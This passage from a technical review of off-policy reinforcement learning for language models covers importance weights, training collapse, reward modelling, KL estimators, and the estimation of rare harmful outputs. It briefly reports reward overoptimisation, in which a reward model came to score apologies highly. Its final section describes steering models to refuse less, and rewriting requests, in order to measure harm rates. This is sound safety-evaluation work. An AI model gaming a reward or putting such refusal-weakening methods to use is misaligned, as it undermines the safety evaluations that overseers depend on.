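The timing of the collapse is more informative. Random steps of size η cover a distance of about η√k after k updates, so at a tenth of the learning rate they would need 100 times as many updates to cover the same distance. Steady movement in one direction would need only ten times as many. With copies every 32 updates, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed collapse from 32 updates to 320, which matches steady movement. Qwen3-8B took twice as many updates to collapse at each learning rate, so its delay also grew tenfold.

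Successive gradients also pointed in unusually similar directions in failing runs. Song and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is near zero when independent noise dominates. The cosine settled near zero in stable runs but stayed elevated through much of training at the two highest learning rates. Near the stability boundary, it rose shortly before collapse. Updates dominated by a few random responses would have kept it near zero.

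Steady movement is not necessarily harmful, since ordinary learning also moves the parameters in a consistent direction. The distance travelled also does not explain collapse by itself. With copies every 32 updates and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 1,400 updates, even though its learning rates added up to 3.5 times the total at which the other runs collapsed.

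These results have limited precision because most settings had one run, and Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the first copy that performed badly. But three runs of the larger Llama model with copies every 32 updates all had the same collapse times.

The fastest collapse is also hard to explain with Marek and Ryabinin's account, in which each new sampler inherits the learner's errors and adds its own. That run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and copied the learner to the sampler every 32 updates, and the first copy was already bad. The learner had therefore failed while training only on the original sampler's responses, so staleness must be able to cause a compounding error even when the sampler never changes.

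### How policy lag reinforces itself

Li and colleagues tracked the two parts of each token's log-ratio during training. The engine discrepancy stayed roughly constant with an 8-bit sampler, while the part caused by staleness, which they call policy lag, grew by two orders of magnitude.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, three times with each method, using responses of up to 377 tokens. In the stale condition, the sampler kept its initial parameters for the whole run. They measured each method's deviation as the KL divergence from an on-policy model trained with the same settings, divided by the typical KL divergence between two independent on-policy runs. A deviation of 1 means the method is as close to on-policy training as another on-policy run typically is. The untrained model's accuracy was 8.2%.

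| Method | 8-bit sampler: deviation | 8-bit: accuracy | Stale sampler: deviation | Stale: accuracy | 8-bit and stale: deviation | 8-bit and stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| Uncorrected gradient | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% | 107 | 0.2% |
| PPO | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% | – | – |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.9 | 27.1% |
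| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% | 28.1 | 18.4% |
| Capped ratios with centering | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% | 2.6 | 30.5% |
| DLC | – | – | 1.9 | 31.7% | 2.2 | 30.3% |

PPO's failure with the stale sampler seems to contradict Marek and Ryabinin's result. The results differ because the two teams clipped different ratios. Li and colleagues measured how far the learner had moved since the start of the current batch, so their clipping did not account for earlier updates. Marek and Ryabinin compared the learner with the sampler's recorded probabilities, so their ratio included all of the staleness.

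With the 8-bit sampler, centering kept the bias at noise level despite summed log-ratios of 8.9, and training matched on-policy accuracy. Sequence weights would have been useless here, since by the log-normal approximation their ESS would be close to zero. With the stale sampler, centering began to fail around step 12, when the summed log-ratio reached a similar size. The damage therefore depends less on the size of the mismatch than on whether the mismatch is related to the direction the learner is moving.

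Staleness creates that relationship. Let Δ_k be the distance and direction that the learner has moved from the sampler after k updates, g_k the on-policy gradient and b_k the bias. Then

$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta(g_k+b_k),\qquad b_k\approx -M\Delta_k$$

where M is a matrix that depends on the correction method. The bias is proportional to the movement so far, and it becomes part of the next movement. In some directions M makes the bias oppose the earlier movement, which keeps it in check. In others the bias adds to it. If it added 10% per update, an initial movement would grow 45-fold in 40 updates.

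For tokens with negative advantages, the bias can add to the learner's earlier movement away from the sampler. Suppose the sampler gives such a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner has already reduced this to 0.05. The stale data include the token ten times as often as on-policy data would, so an update without a ratio gives it ten times too much weight. When the learner's probability has fallen to 0.01, the weight is 50 times too large. For tokens with positive advantages, the bias slows further movement. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the stale data give it only a quarter of the correct weight.

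The measurements fit this explanation. At step 20 of the centered runs, the average log-ratio was −0.66 for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for tokens with positive advantages. When the ratios were capped, the two groups had similar averages. The bias of the centered gradient grew in proportion to the distance the learner had moved, and by step 40 it was 2.5 times as large as the noise between two on-policy gradients.

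Li and colleagues also tried to predict the bias from the log-ratios. Up to step 20, the predicted direction had a cosine as high as 0.55 with the measured one, compared with at most 0.07 for noise. But the prediction for the centered runs at step 20 was 136 times too large. Replacing the linear approximation with exact weights made it only about four times too large, but lowered the cosine to 0.28. The feedback equation therefore helps describe the mechanism but predicts the size of the error poorly.

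### Where token ratios stop working

Capped token ratios remove much of this feedback, as long as few tokens reach the cap. On Qwen3-1.7B they stopped working at step 11, when the ESS of the ratios fell below half and the model began to deviate from on-policy training. The deviation was 152 by step 30, and by step 40 accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, from 33.4% before training.

This resembles the collapse that Huang and colleagues observed. They treat a low ESS as a sign of high variance, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as a sign that the cap is removing too much of the correction, so that bias returns. Under a cap, a wide spread of ratios causes both bias and high variance, so the ESS cannot be used to tell them apart.

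The bias measurements do not resolve this either. Li and colleagues found that with capped ratios, the bias on Qwen3-0.6B was no larger than the noise, but accuracy was only 20.9%. A bias of that size could matter if it persisted over many updates, and so could the noise. They did not report the same measurement for Qwen3-1.7B, where the ratios failed at step 11.

The two studies also calculate the ESS differently, with Li and colleagues using the ratios of individual tokens and Huang and colleagues using sequence weights. For responses of 12,288 independent tokens with log-normal weights, the normal ESS ratio of 0.55 in Huang and colleagues' tool-use task would correspond to a token-level ESS of 99.995%. A developer who waited for the token-level ESS to fall to 50% would act far too late, so neither threshold applies to the other measure.

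### The discrepancy–lag correction

Li and colleagues use their analysis to design the discrepancy–lag correction (DLC), which treats the two parts of the mismatch differently:

$$\hat g=\sum_t A_t\,(m_t\rho_t s_t-C_t),\qquad C_t=\sum_v q_v m_v\rho_v s_v$$

Here ρ_t is the part of the token ratio caused by staleness, m_t is 0 if PPO clipping drops the token and 1 otherwise, and s_t is the token's score. C_t is the average of the weighted scores under the sampler's distribution, which DLC estimates from the 128 most likely tokens, as score centering does. ρ_t corrects for policy lag, and subtracting C_t removes the drift caused by the engine discrepancy. DLC combines this update with the earlier rule of copying the parameters when the token-level ESS falls below half.

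On Qwen3-1.7B, DLC had a final deviation of 0.6 and an average accuracy of 51.9%. Capped ratios with the same copying rule had a deviation of 2.6 and an average accuracy of 36.6%, and one of the three runs still collapsed. The copying rule helps, but new copies reduce both bias and variance, so its success does not favour either explanation.

The results for Qwen3-8B, from one run per method, are less favourable. DLC scored 49.6%, slightly below capped ratios (51.0%) and capped ratios with centering (51.8%). Score centering alone reached 51.4% despite a deviation of 89, so a model can move far from the on-policy result without losing much accuracy. VCPO scored 42.6%, but this was not a fair test of the original method because Li and colleagues calculated its learning rate from capped weights and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). VCPO's square-root rule was meant for adaptive optimisers.

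DLC is also slow in its present form. It took 113 seconds per step on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 50 seconds for on-policy training, though an unnecessary calculation in the software accounted for about 19 of the 113 seconds. In a more realistic test, the sampler received new parameters after every step but could lag by up to four versions. DLC scored 55.9% at 80 seconds per step, and capped token ratios scored 52.9% at 44 seconds per step.

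### Errors that interact

Variance and bias can also affect each other. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that variance can build up over many updates and degrade the distribution that training aims for. Each noisy update changes the model that the next update starts from, so the errors may not average out. If this is right, reducing variance could prevent what later looks like bias.

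Another complication is that the advantages can be stale as well as the weights. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, point out that a token can have the right ratio and still have the wrong advantage, because an old sampler wrote the rest of the response. Write w for the weight that training uses, r for the exact token ratio, Â for the estimated advantage and A for the correct one. The error in their product is

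$$w\hat A-rA=(w-r)A+r(\hat A-A)+(w-r)(\hat A-A)$$

Reducing one source of bias can make the whole update worse if another source was offsetting it. Suppose the exact ratio is 2 and the correct advantage is 0.5, so their product should be 1. If a cap lowers the ratio to 1.2 and the stale ending raises the advantage to 0.8, the product is 0.96, which is nearly right. Correcting only the advantage gives 0.6, and correcting only the ratio gives 1.6.

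The variance has a similar interaction, because the squared weight multiplies the uncertainty in the advantage. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of both corrections with samplers 8, 12 and 16 updates behind, and found that strengthening one could help or hurt, depending on the setting of the other. Their method, COPC, masks token ratios and uses clipped ratios to correct the advantages from a value model. It beat the best asynchronous alternative by 2.0 points on mathematics with tools and 2.8 points on search. On search, it remained stable throughout training, while most of the alternatives collapsed late.

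### An experiment to separate the explanations

Current evidence points more strongly to bias than to variance as a general cause of collapse. Training can collapse even when every weight is 1, so large weights are not necessary, and removing drift prevents collapse under severe engine mismatch. It is unclear whether large weights alone can cause collapse, because every run with truncated sequence weights had both high variance and a bias from the cap. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and much of it from responses of a few hundred to two thousand tokens. The tasks had answers that software could check. Sequence weights are much more uneven for long responses, so variance may matter more for them than it did in most of these tests.

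A direct test would start from a setting where truncated sequence weights reliably lead to collapse, then compare two new runs. It should use plain SGD, because adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient and could change the update size when the noise changes.

One run would train on fresh on-policy responses. At each step, it would take the capped weights from the same step of the collapsed run, rescale them to average 1, and multiply each response's gradient by one drawn at random. A few responses would dominate the updates, as in the collapsed run, but the weights would not depend on what the responses say. The average update would still be the on-policy gradient, so a collapse would show that variance alone can cause one.

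The other run would keep the stale sampler, the cap, the learning rate and the copying schedule, but use 16 times as many responses per update. This would cut the gradient's standard deviation to a quarter without changing its bias, provided the researchers use the plain estimator and a fixed baseline. If training still collapsed after about the same number of updates, bias would be the likely cause. If it became stable, the original collapse must have depended on variance. Repeating both runs with responses of 500 and 10,000 tokens would show whether the answer changes with length.

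## What reweighting does to reward models, preference losses and KL penalties

In most of the training runs described so far, software could check the answers, but training a model to follow human preferences depends on people's judgements, usually about which of two responses is better. These judgements are slow to collect, so developers gather them for responses from an early version of the model and keep using them as the model changes.

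### A comparison carries two sequence weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model R to the comparisons. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the usual loss is

$$\ell_R=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. They then train the policy to earn high scores. As it changes, its responses become less like those in the comparisons, and its scores can keep rising while the quality of its responses stagnates or falls. This is called overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

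*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats training a reward model on an old policy's responses and using it to score a new policy's responses as an off-policy problem. Its argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit for the old policy's responses differs from the best fit for the new policy's. More comparisons from the old policy do not remove the resulting error. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, unweighted training with enough data would find the right scores wherever the old policy gives responses, and reweighting would only add variance.

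To fit the reward model for the current policy p using comparisons from the old policy q, each loss needs the weight

$$w_{\text{pair}}=\frac{p(y^+|x)\,p(y^-|x)}{q(y^+|x)\,q(y^-|x)}=w(x,y^+)\,w(x,y^-)$$

The probability that a person prefers y⁺ cancels because it does not depend on which model wrote the responses. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the mean squared pair weight for a prompt is the square of the mean squared sequence weight. The ESS as a share of the sample is also squared, falling from 50% to 25% in the example with the refusal and the harmful answer.

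For log-normal weights, squaring the share changes it from exp(−v) to exp(−2v). In the running example, this lowers the share from 67% to 45% at 1,000 tokens and from 1.8% to 0.034% at 10,000. A set of 100,000 comparisons of 10,000-token responses would have an effective sample size of about 34.

The gap between policies is also much larger for reward models than in the running example. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty as an exponential tilt of the original policy, with weights proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With Ackermann and colleagues' default β of 0.05, a response would get about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 lower. Real training moves the policy toward this optimum but stops short of it.

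### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), alternates between training the policy on 100,000 generated responses and refitting the reward model to the original comparisons with new importance weights, so it needs no new human labels. In each round, the KL penalty keeps the policy near its version at the start of that round instead of near the original model.

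The error of the reweighted reward model provably shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the bound on that error is proportional to the largest pair weight. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

Exact weights would be useless for their language models. They had 278,496 comparisons of short texts. If the KL divergence from the original policy were 10 per response, the bound from Ma and colleagues would make those comparisons worth less than a thousandth of one fresh comparison, and Ackermann and colleagues plot KL divergences on a scale that runs to 80. They therefore replace each pair weight with

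$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{w_{\text{pair}}}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{pair}}}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001$$

This weight cannot exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of 0.986. The comparisons therefore count almost equally, and the theorem about exact weights does not apply. Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in one response of 106 tokens would need an exponent of about 0.009, although Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent used here as roughly giving that mean.

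In the main experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled the comparisons and later judged the trained policies' responses against reference answers. With three rounds of OCRM, the win rate on summarising Reddit posts rose from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter one. On a chatbot task, the gains were about 3 points. An ablation on the smaller Pythia model, with one run per method, indicates where the gains came from:

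| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with value model and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the standard deviation between runs in the main experiment, which was nearly 3 points. The third round adds more, but it also changes the KL reference again.

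Refitting the reward model may help even with equal weights, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors specific to the first reward model. A run with η = 0 would test this by refitting the reward model without reweighting, but that control is missing. As η rose from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate showed no clear trend (74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%), though it stayed above PPO's 64.4%.

OCRM improved the win rate as well as the score it was training on. With GPT-4.1 nano supplying both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. This is evidence that the trained policy better satisfies the judge whose preferences the reward model was fitted to. No people judged the results, and the experiments did not measure harmful behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends evaluating such policies with independent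 tests as well as with the reward model used in training.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model to the policy's changing hidden states. This avoids pair weights altogether.

### Importance-weighted preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the comparisons came from the reference model p_ref, the sequence weight is w = p/p_ref, and the loss is

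$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log w(x,y^+)-\beta\log w(x,y^-)\big)$$

The DPO loss contains only the logarithms of the sequence weights, so a huge ratio does not produce a huge loss. But DPO averages this loss over the reference model's responses, no matter how far the policy has moved from that model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why this matters by expanding the loss for a small difference d between the two log-weights:

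$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta d}{2}+\frac{\beta^2d^2}{8}$$

The linear term makes the policy favour preferred responses, and the squared term keeps it near the reference model. If the responses came from the current policy, the squared term would have the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant. With old responses, the squared term restrains the policy only on those responses, so probability can move to other responses that nobody has compared.

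IS-DPO multiplies the loss by the full pair weight, without length normalisation, and caps the weight. The paper's text describes a cap, but its printed formula takes a maximum. A cap of e (about 2.7) worked best. In a toy problem with four possible responses, the weighted squared term had nearly the same gradient direction as the KL penalty at every β tested. Without weights, the two directions could become opposed when β was small.

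With real text, the weights seem mainly to shrink the updates. The average ratio on the training responses fell during training, so fewer comparisons influenced the updates. For example, if a preferred response has become ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the pair weight is 1/10,000 and the comparison has almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. They also argue that importance sampling prevents updates outside the reference model's support, but Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model's raw output gives every response some probability. In practice, the limit is that the comparisons include only a tiny part of what the policy can write.

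On summarisation with weak regularisation, most other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue data from Anthropic, as win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
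| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The length penalty improved results when the reward model was the judge but made them much worse when GPT-4 was, so it matters that IS-DPO improved on DPO with both judges. Although the dataset is called Helpful and Harmless, GPT-4 was asked only which response was more helpful, so its judgments are evidence of greater helpfulness but do not measure harmlessness.

An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), leaves the sampler out of the weight. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, use the geometric mean of the policy's token probabilities. By default they divide each probability by the average probability the policy would give to a token it sampled itself:

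$$w_{\text{WPO}}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v p(v|x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The weight of a comparison is the product of this quantity for its two responses. It is length-normalised, so it does not collapse as responses get longer, but it is not an importance weight. In the earlier example, the exact weights are 2/3 for the refusal and 4 for the harmful answer, so the harmful answer should count six times as much. If each answer is treated as one token, WPO gives 1.15 for the refusal and 0.77 for the harmful answer, so the harmful answer counts less. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's unadjusted version would be correct only if the sampler gave every response the same probability. However, Zhou and colleagues trained on comparisons of responses from many models, including GPT-4, and an exact ratio would have required those models' probabilities.

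AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length. Averaged over five runs, WPO raised the win rate on this test from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama model. Scores barely changed on MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as judge. Adding the policy's own responses to the data helped much more, raising ordinary DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rates to 37.9% and 44.2%. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three.

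*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that preference data from the current policy was sometimes less effective than data from other models, and concluded that distribution shift may not be the main factor. The diversity and quality of the responses also matter, and importance weights cannot improve either.

### Three estimators of a KL penalty

Many training methods penalise the KL divergence of the learner p from a reference model p_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. Let z = p_ref/p be the reference model's probability divided by the learner's for a sampled token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analyse the three common estimators:

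| Estimator | Formula | Average over the learner's own tokens | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log z | KL(p‖p_ref) | Zero |
| k2 | ½(log z)² | Biased | Gradient of KL(p‖p_ref) |
| k3 | z − 1 − log z | KL(p‖p_ref) | Gradient of KL(p_ref‖p) |

Only k3 contains the ratio z itself, so only k3 has the ratio's heavy tail. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, then z is 100, k1 is −4.6, k2 is 10.6 and k3 is 94.4.

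The term z − 1 that k3 adds to k1 averages zero. It usually reduces variance when the models are close but increases it when they are far apart. For whole responses with log-normal ratios, k1 has a variance of v and k3 has a variance of exp(v) − 1 − v, so k3 has the lower variance only when v is below about 1.26. At v = 4, the variance of k3 is about 50, compared with 4 for k1. The bias formula in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives k2 an average of 4 at the same v, twice the true KL divergence.

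Most systems apply the KL estimators to each token and add up the results. This avoids multiplying the token ratios across the whole response, but one rare token can still dominate the sum. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators to whole responses and found that k3 and its gradient had rare but extreme spikes that destabilized training, while k2 was stable.

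The ratio in k3 is easy to invert by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues print k3 with p/p_ref instead of p_ref/p in the added term, which makes its average the KL divergence plus the chi-square divergence. If their code matches the formula, the KL divergences they report are too high.

An unbiased estimate can also have the wrong gradient. The learner affects both the logarithm in the KL divergence and which tokens are sampled, and differentiating an estimate misses the effect on sampling. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and the learner gives it 40% of the time. Each answer is one token, and the learner's only parameter is the log-odds of the harmful answer. The correct gradient is 0.43. On average, differentiating k2 gives 0.43, k3 gives 0.30 and k1 gives zero. Over several tokens, even k2 gives only part of the gradient, because a token also affects how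 far the models diverge later in the response.

### KL penalties on stale samples

All of these averages assume that the learner generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither KL divergence on tokens from any other source. In the last example, suppose a stale sampler generates the answers and gives the harmful one 20% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.31, but k3 averages 0.20 and k1 averages −0.05, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative.

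Using k1 as a loss also becomes harmful on stale data. Its gradient does not involve the reference model, because p_ref does not depend on the learner's parameters. Reducing the loss therefore acts as a constant negative reward, which produces the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe and moves the learner away from the sampler. In the example, this makes the harmful answer more likely, although the penalty was meant to bring its rate back towards 10%.

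*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects k3 by multiplying it by the token ratio r = p/q, where q is the sampler's probability. For a given prefix, this gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the next-token distributions. It also fixes the gradient. Writing s for the gradient of log p,

$$\nabla_\theta\,k_3=(1-z)\,s,\qquad \nabla_\theta\,(r\,k_3)=r\,\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\;s$$

The troublesome ratio disappears because r·z = p_ref/q does not depend on the learner's parameters. The earlier token had a probability of 0.001 under the learner and 0.1 under the reference model, so the uncorrected loss multiplies s by −99, a huge push to make the token more likely. If the sampler gave the token a probability of 0.002, the corrected loss multiplies s by −2.3. DeepSeek argues that the unbounded multipliers produce noisy updates that degrade later samples and destabilise training.

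The correction has this effect only if the gradient passes through r. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead suggests multiplying such losses by an importance weight that is treated as a constant when differentiating. This corrects for the stale sampler but keeps k3's gradient of the reversed KL divergence. The multiplier in the example would then be −49.5. The paper adds that many earlier methods worked without any off-policy correction.

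As with token-weighted gradients, neither version corrects for the prefix. An exact correction over whole responses would need the sequence weight. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) adopts DeepSeek's estimator but writes it with the probabilities of whole outputs, which, taken literally, would reintroduce the sequence weight.

### Which estimator works best in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the KL estimators k1 and k3, each used either as a loss or as a deduction from the reward. A deduction from the reward affects every token's update, so it can account for a token's effect on later divergence. Of the four options, only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for whole responses when training is on-policy.

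They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gave the best results. It was also stable with k3 in the loss, the option GRPO made popular, but the models scored lower. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength. For Qwen at the weakest penalty, the average relative gains from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

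Using k1 as a loss often made on-policy training unstable, even though its average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added variance caused this. If so, noise can destabilise training even without bias, which the experiments on truncated sequence weights could not establish.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with samplers 5, 10 and 20 updates behind the model being trained. None of the four options has the correct gradient for whole responses here, but the same two remained stable, even when training without a penalty was unstable. They did not test DeepSeek's corrected k3, which DeepSeek supports with a theoretical argument but no comparison of training runs. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

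Another way to reduce the noise is to average over possible next tokens instead of relying on the one sampled. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found that this made training more stable when they fine-tuned a model to control the sentiment of its text. It also more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

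The evidence for better KL estimates concerns stability, test scores and the trade-off between KL and reward. One purpose of the penalty is to stop a policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model. Shah and colleagues' experiments could not test this because they checked answers with software instead of a learned reward model. A direct test would train policies against the same learned reward model with different KL estimators, then have independent judges compare the policies' responses at equal reward-model scores.

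## Can reweighted samples support an estimate of harm?

Whether importance weights help to estimate rare harm depends mostly on where the samples come from. An evaluator can build a sampler that produces harm often, or may have only the logs of an old model. If f is the harm indicator and μ is the target's rate of harm, the plain estimator from N responses has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu\,\bar w_{\text{harm}}-\mu^2}{N}$$

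where w̄_harm is the average weight of the harmful responses that the target would give. In direct sampling w̄_harm is 1, so weighting reduces the variance only if w̄_harm is below 1.

Suppose the target model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and an evaluator builds a sampler that gives one 10% of the time, with the same mix of harmful responses. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.001, and 1,000 samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 10% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million samples for the same precision. If the only data are logs from an old model that gave harmful responses once in 100,000 times, each harmful response has a weight of 10, and the variance is ten times that of direct sampling with the same number of samples. A set of 10,000 logged responses then has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones.

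Old logs can help estimate a new model's harm if the old model did the same harmful things more often. But the weights of long responses also vary with things unrelated to harm, such as wording. And the old model's logs are least likely to contain the harms that the new model introduces.

### A sampler that produces harm on purpose

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a target model responds harmfully to one fixed query. They sample from the same model after shifting its internal activations to make it refuse less often, a technique called activation steering.

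The ideal sampler would be the target's own distribution restricted to harmful responses. Every response would then have weight μ, so the estimate would have no variance. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the steered model closest to it in KL divergence. This divergence determines how many samples the estimate needs, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's result on rare events.

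Strong steering produces more harm but also moves the sampler further from the target, and the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. One is to mix the two models at every token:

$$q_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}}+\alpha\,p,\qquad \frac{p}{q_{\text{mix}}}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, no token ratio can exceed 2, but the ratios multiply, so the weight of a T-token sequence can reach 2^T. Another way to limit the weight is to switch to sampling from the unmodified target after the first few tokens, which gives every later token a ratio of 1. If the switch comes after ten tokens and α is 0.5, the sequence weight cannot exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

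Handing over early makes sense because the opening words of a response often determine whether the model helps or refuses. It would work less well for a harm that develops late in a response, since steering the opening might not make that harm more common.

Mixing whole responses would give a tighter limit. The evaluator could sample each response from the target with probability α and from the steered model otherwise. If the evaluator then computes the weight from the combined distribution, the sequence weight cannot exceed 1/α at any length.

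Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. A trained judge model scored each response. They chose the steering strength, mixing proportion and handover point using 10% of the requests, then applied the same settings to every request. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples, and they report that weighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

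They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Weighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The direct samples are informative even without reweighting. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74% of them at least once when 10,000 responses were sampled at random for each request. A test with one response per request would miss nearly all of this risk.

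### What the direct samples could not check

The comparison excludes every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harm. This removes 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, but 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore provides the least evidence about the safest models, where weighting would be most useful.

The reference values are also imprecise near the limit. If the true rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples will contain one harmful response on average, and none 37% of the time. Leaving out the cases with none raises the average reference value to about 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimate would look too low. Angell and colleagues' claim that 500 samples can measure probabilities of about one in 10,000 depends on such comparisons.

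Some estimates are far smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. No practical number of direct samples could confirm the Phi-4 figure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and one version raised Qwen's estimate to 14%. The zero could mean that Qwen handles the original wording safely, or that the steered sampler missed Qwen's harmful responses.

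They did check the high estimates for rewritten requests. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses directly from Llama-3.1-8B to the original and 100 to its most harmful rewrite. At least one response was harmful for 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites.

The estimate can be zero with no sign of error, as in the earlier example of a response missing from the sample. It can also be too low when the sample does contain harm. Suppose the target can do harm in two ways, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Steering raises the probability of one to 10% but lowers the other to one in ten million. With 1,000 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be about one in 10,000, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

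Mixing does not solve this, because even if half of the samples came from the target, the second kind of harm would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples. Tuning does not solve it either, because the search for good settings uses only harmful responses that the trial samplers produced. Evaluators could compare samplers built in different ways, such as by steering, prompting and fine-tuning. They could also look for harmful responses with weights above 1, which the sampler produces less often than the target does.

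In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces highly toxic stories. The estimate was within 4% of a reference from about a million direct samples. When they reused the same samples with lower toxicity thresholds, the estimates were 20% too low after the smallest change and 58% too low after the largest. Weights can in theory correct for any definition of harm, but here the correct average depended on responses that the sampler had rarely produced.

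The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a model that gives one harmful response in a million will appear to do so about a hundred times as often. Drawing more samples will not remove this error.

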